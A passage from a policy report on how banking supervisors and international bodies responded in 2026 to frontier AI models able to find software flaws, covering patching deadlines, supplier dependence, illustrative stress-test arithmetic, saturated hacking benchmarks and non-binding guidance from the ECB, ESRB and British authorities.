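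OpenAI took a route that may suit smaller banks better. In June, it began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A bank with two security employees can benefit from the model through its usual supplier without being vetted itself. The drawback is that many small banks may rely on the same supplier and model.

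Governments have mostly widened access by negotiating with AI companies. Axios reports that OpenAI has partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia is on that list.

### Smaller vendors and poorer countries

Adrian and colleagues write that emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs) depend on much the same shared infrastructure as rich countries, but often have fewer defensive resources, weaker supervisory capacity and less access to frontier tools. Even when a global supplier releases a patch everywhere at once, institutions in EMDEs may install it later because they lack staff.

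In the forty-bank example, if the average repair takes 40 days instead of 20, total exposure from the second day onward rises from 724 to about 1,520 bank-days. If the flaw is in a custom program and its small vendor needs 30 days to write a patch, the banks accumulate another 1,200 bank-days of exposure before they can start repairs. Cutting the vendor's time to 10 days would avoid 800 of those bank-days.

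Giving one such vendor a good model and help using it may therefore do more than giving the model to several of its customers. Because computing power is scarce in EMDEs, Adrian and colleagues similarly recommend that authorities concentrate frontier AI on the financial software these countries depend on, especially software from vendors that serve payment systems and other market infrastructure. They also recommend stopgap controls and closer monitoring of transactions until patches arrive.

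There is little public evidence that this has happened. None of the financial institutions named in the access announcements described here is based in Africa or Latin America, although Anthropic has not named most of its partners. A deputy governor of Brazil's central bank joined Sellitto on the October panel, which discussed emerging economies' limited technology and resources.

Access alone would not close the gap, because somebody has to pay for the repairs. Georgieva said in June that patching costs money and that countries need room in their budgets for it (Stan, 2026, *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*). Help from AI companies covers only part of the cost. Of the up to $139 million in support that Anthropic announced in April and August, $135 million was credit for using its models. Credits can pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but not for the staff who test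 and install them.

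## What have authorities asked of financial institutions?

Authorities have mostly asked financial institutions to do familiar things faster, such as fixing flaws, checking on suppliers and practicing recovery from an attack. Few of the official documents from 2026 create new legal duties. Crisanto and colleagues found that authorities in different countries were reinforcing their existing rules on cyber risk instead of writing separate ones for AI. Authorities usually advise institutions to consider using AI as a defensive tool and to have people check its work.

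### Planning for the breach

The IMF assumes in its advice that some attacks will succeed. If a bank faces 50 serious attempts a year and has a 98 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. If the bank halves its failure rate to 1 percent, the chance is still about 40 percent.

The bank also has to limit what a successful attacker can do. If segmentation confines the intruder to one system instead of ten, and the bank restores that system in one day instead of five, it loses a fiftieth as much service. Adrian and colleagues want operational resilience, the ability to keep services running through a failure, to become a central concern, at least until attackers and defenders reach a new balance. They write that supervisors have long treated resilience as secondary to financial strength.

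Containment and recovery are less useful against data theft, because a bank can't take back stolen data the way it can restore a ledger. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, gives a hypothetical example in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Foreign intelligence services gain lasting access to most large EU banks within three months and secretly copy their plans and customer data. Because every service keeps running, there is nothing to restore, and prevention and detection are the only useful defenses.

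### Why banks spend too little on their own

A bank bears only part of the loss when hackers break into its systems. Its customers, other banks and businesses waiting for payments bear the rest, so the bank has little reason to spend money protecting them. Adrian and colleagues give this as a reason for public intervention, citing *Cyber Risk, Market Failures, and Financial Stability* by Kopp, Kaffenberger and Wilson (2017) and *Some Principles for Regulating Cyber Risk* by Kashyap and Wetherilt (2019).

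An invented example shows how the gap arises. If a bank spends x million dollars a year on security, its yearly chance of a breach is 0.20 × e^(−x/5). A breach costs the bank $100 million and everyone else $300 million.

| | Spending that is best for the bank | Spending that is best for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $6.9 million | $13.9 million |
| Chance of a breach | 5% | 1.25% |
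| Expected loss to the bank | $5 million | $1.25 million |
| Expected loss to others | $15 million | $3.75 million |

Doubling the budget would cost another $6.9 million and prevent $15 million in expected losses. But the bank would save only $3.75 million of that, so it keeps the lower budget. With this formula, the shortfall in spending is 5 × ln(1 + E/L) million dollars, where L is the bank's own loss and E is everyone else's. The shortfall is largest for firms whose failure hurts others much more than themselves, such as a small company that runs a payment service for a whole country.

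The argument has limits, because banks may spend too much on security that only diverts thieves to other banks. Existing rules already push spending up, and nobody seems to have measured the remaining shortfall. The case for public action is clearer for work that benefits everyone, such as sharing details of a flaw in widely used software, because the bank that does the work gets only a small part of the benefit.

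### The seven recommendations

Adrian and colleagues address their recommendations to national authorities, who are free to ignore them. In short, authorities should:

1. Include AI-enabled attacks on shared technology in their monitoring of financial stability.
2. Oversee large cloud and AI suppliers as a risk to the whole system, as well as to each customer.
3. Coordinate cyber preparations with energy, telecommunications and other sectors.
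4. Run exercises that combine outages with their effects on cash, funding and markets.
5. Require prompt, standardized reports of cyber incidents.
6. Coordinate safety testing of AI models, and rules for them, across borders.
7. Make sure that supervisors and institutions have enough money, staff and expertise.

Two of the original headings are misleading. The recommendation on incident reports appears under "AI-Specific Disclosure and Transparency Standards", and the one on money and staff appears under "Frontier AI Monitoring Capacity". Most of the recommendations would have been good advice before Mythos. The exercises are the most useful addition because they could show how long an outage can last before it threatens financial stability, a question the IMF's May post left open.

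### How a joint stress test would run

An ordinary liquidity test assumes that a bank's computers work and that it can therefore sell bonds when depositors withdraw their money. A cyber exercise may end once technicians have restored the service. Neither would identify a bank that has plenty of bonds but can't deliver them to a buyer because the settlement system is down.

Adrian and colleagues want exercises to cover both halves but don't give a design. One could work as follows, with invented numbers.

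The authorities first choose a scenario, such as the ESRB's most severe one. In it, a hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false rumors about them, then leaks its AI model so that criminals can join in. Banks and system operators then work out which services would stop, which workarounds they have and how long a clean restoration would take. They might conclude, for example, that ten of forty banks could receive payments but not send any for three days.

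Supervisors then calculate what this does to the other thirty. One of them has $9 billion in cash and $100 billion in deposits. It normally pays out and receives $4 billion a day, but now a quarter of the incoming money doesn't arrive. The rumors also lead its depositors to withdraw $1 billion on the first day, and the withdrawals double each day.

| Day | Cash in the morning | Payments that don't arrive | Withdrawals | Cash in the evening |
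|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| 2 | $7 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 3 | $4 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | −$1 billion |

This bank runs out of cash on the third day, even though nobody has attacked it. If the other twenty-nine banks are in the same position, the thirty together have to raise $30 billion at once by selling bonds. If every $10 billion of sales lowers bond prices by 0.5 percent, prices fall by 1.5 percent, and a bank that holds $20 billion of these bonds loses $300 million. The supervisors would include those losses in the next day's calculation.

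In the last step, the authorities repeat the test with their own countermeasures. The central bank might lend against the bonds so that nobody has to sell them. Adrian and colleagues want central banks to include such lending in their contingency plans for cyberattacks. But a loan reaches the bank through a payment system, so the test should also cover an outage of that system.

The most useful result would be a deadline for recovery. In this example, the ten banks must be working again by the end of the second day. The withdrawal rate is the weakest assumption, because the limited evidence ranges from the sudden Bulgarian bank run of 2014 to slow declines at small American banks. If withdrawals in the example started at $0.5 billion instead of $1 billion, the cash would last one day longer. A serious test would therefore try several withdrawal rates and report a range of deadlines.

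The Bank of England's 2027 stress test of operational resilience will include a frontier AI scenario and examine the consequences for financial stability, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In October, the industry group CMORG simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. The Bank also scheduled a December exercise on how authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents.

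The G7 countries have also agreed on an exercise. The G7 has no legal power over banks, so national authorities would have to impose any duties that follow.

Euro area banks would start such a test with good finances. In November, the ECB told finance ministers in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) that the banks' capital and liquidity were robust. That would help them meet the withdrawals but would not shorten the time it takes to restore a payment system.

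### Tests that no longer measure the models

To choose a realistic scenario, supervisors need to know what AI models can do, but the standard tests are becoming less useful for this. Mythos scored 100 percent on Cybench, a common set of hacking tasks. Researchers call such a test saturated, because a more capable model would get the same score.

Adrian and colleagues warn that authorities who rely on such scores, or on developers' own certificates, may underestimate the models. Relying on these scores also weakens their first recommendation, which includes watching for AI capability thresholds that would sharply cut the time to respond, because a score already at its maximum can't show that a model has crossed another threshold.

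Supervisors can partly avoid the problem by testing banks as well as models. They could have security testers attack a bank under controlled conditions with the best available model, then record how far the testers get and how soon the bank notices. The results would be out of date after a few new models were released, but they would measure the bank's actual defenses. The Bank of England is updating CBEST, its program of tests that imitate real attackers, to reflect what attackers can now do.

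### The European deadline

The ECB made the firmest request. On July 7, Buch (2026), who chairs its Supervisory Board, sent the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* to the chief executives of the large euro area banks that the ECB supervises directly. Each bank had to assess the new threats and submit an action plan by October 31, with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and dates.

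The letter is based on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has set binding rules on technology risk for financial firms since January 2025. The letter is not a law, but a bank that ignored it would have to explain why to a supervisor with legal powers.

Buch asked banks to start with internet-facing systems, apply more patches and apply them faster, improve monitoring, and check whether their suppliers are ready. Over the longer term, she wants them to replace outdated technology and practice recovering from severe attacks. She supports using AI tools to find flaws and defend systems, provided that banks assess the risks first, validate the tools, and keep people in charge of them.

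To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider changes to inspections and other supervisory work case by case. This was sensible, since supervision takes time from the same specialists who have to deal with the flaws. The ESRB acknowledges that rules on testing and approving changes can slow defenders. But an action plan also takes work, and the emergency patches for PHP came out ten days before the plans were due.

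The ECB has not yet published findings from the plans. It was still reviewing them in December, and Buch said it would share its findings and good practices with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*.

A separate annual review found deficiencies at 92 percent of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to Walker (2026) in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. These figures give some idea of the starting point, but they don't show how many of the weaknesses would let an attacker stop payments.

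The ESRB published its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on the same day as Buch's letter. The warning is general, sets no deadline of its own and is aimed mainly at the authorities that oversee the EU's financial sector. In June, the ESRB had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to its press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

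The ESRB is less hopeful about defensive AI than the IMF was in May. It expects the benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years and attackers to gain more in the meantime. It therefore wants the EU to get timely access to new models. It also warns that giving access only to some institutions or countries would fragment the EU's financial market.

### British advice without new rules

In May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement for regulated financial firms and market infrastructures, such as payment systems. They asked firms to repair flaws faster, with automation where appropriate, and to consider AI-enabled defenses that can keep up with AI-driven attacks. They said the statement was not intended to introduce new expectations, although existing resilience rules still bind these firms.

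By the autumn, British authorities were giving more specific advice on how to use the tools. On September 2, the FCA published observations from firms, again without new rules. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that they cover "harness engineering", meaning the controls and processes around a model that make its output useful, safe and reliable. A harness might control which files the model can read and automatically test each flaw it reports. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* series has an article on the same subject. Since July, the Bank has also run a forum where institutions with access to advanced models share what they learn with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre.

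On November 19, the authorities published effective practices for AI, which are also non-binding. They warned that access to advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence", Financial News reports. One reason is that a model can give different results each time it checks the same system, so a bank that relies on a single scan may be less safe than it thinks. If a model finds a certain flaw in 60 percent of its scans, one scan has a 40 percent chance of missing it, and three independent scans have about a 6 percent chance of all missing it.

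In the practices, the authorities also call for human oversight that is "capable of changing outcomes", so an officer who approves everything would not be enough. They want firms to look for weaknesses continuously instead of periodically, starting with systems that outsiders can reach. Alongside the practices, they opened a consultation, which runs until February 26, 2027, on guidance that explains how existing rules apply to cyber risk. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the FCA, said that "our response shouldn't always be more rules."

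### The United States and the Financial Stability Board

American authorities mainly rely on existing bank regulation and guidance for the sector, according to Adrian and colleagues. The regulation is binding on banks, but the Federal Reserve's 2025 cybersecurity report is not. The report named AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes and dependence on outside suppliers as emerging challenges. It came out before Mythos, so it is a poor guide to the Fed's current view of AI that finds flaws by itself.

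Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, has long argued that small banks should not face requirements designed for the largest ones. Her argument is about bank supervision in general and is not specific to AI.

The ECB sent its deadline only to large banks, so the contrast with Europe is smaller than it first appears. Tailoring makes sense for costs that are as high for a small bank as for a large one. If a plan and the tools for it cost $2 million, that is 0.02 percent of revenue for a bank that earns $10 billion a year, but 4 percent for one that earns $50 million. But the risk from a shared flaw doesn't fall in proportion to a bank's size, and the ESRB warns that the weakest link may affect the whole system. A small bank could reasonably write a shorter plan, but it shouldn't take longer to patch an internet-facing server.

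In a letter published on August 31, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI. He asked governments to support the safe release and use of AI models as a priority, and financial firms to ensure that they can respond and recover, according to the FSB (2026). The letter isn't binding, and the requests that the FSB highlights don't include using AI for defense. Bank supervisors can't ensure the safe release of models themselves, since they don't decide when an AI company releases one.

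### Calls for faster answers

On December 3, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

The complaint about speed has some merit. If AI has kept to the pace that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks it can complete doubled again between Buch's letter and early December, while the ECB was still reviewing the plans. The British consultation ends in February 2027, and the stress test comes later that year.

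Supervisors could answer that banks don't need to wait for any of this. Crisanto and colleagues argue that AI requires institutions to carry out established practices faster and more intensively, but doesn't change the foundations of cyber resilience. Within two months of the Mythos announcement, the British authorities had told firms to speed up repairs. Hasty instructions can also do damage, for example if a patching deadline is so short that banks skip their tests. Still, the ECB could publish a few pages of early findings from the plans and correct them later, which would probably help banks more than a polished analysis in the spring.

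The complaint about technology companies is harder to answer. Banks must wait for their suppliers' patches, and the incentive problem is worse for suppliers, which may bear hardly any of their customers' losses. Yet Buch holds banks fully accountable for risks from outsourced technology services and suggests that they require fast repairs in their contracts. A large bank may be able to negotiate this with a very large software company, but a small one probably can't.

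The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require software makers to deal with vulnerabilities throughout the life of their products, but it doesn't apply in full until December 2027.
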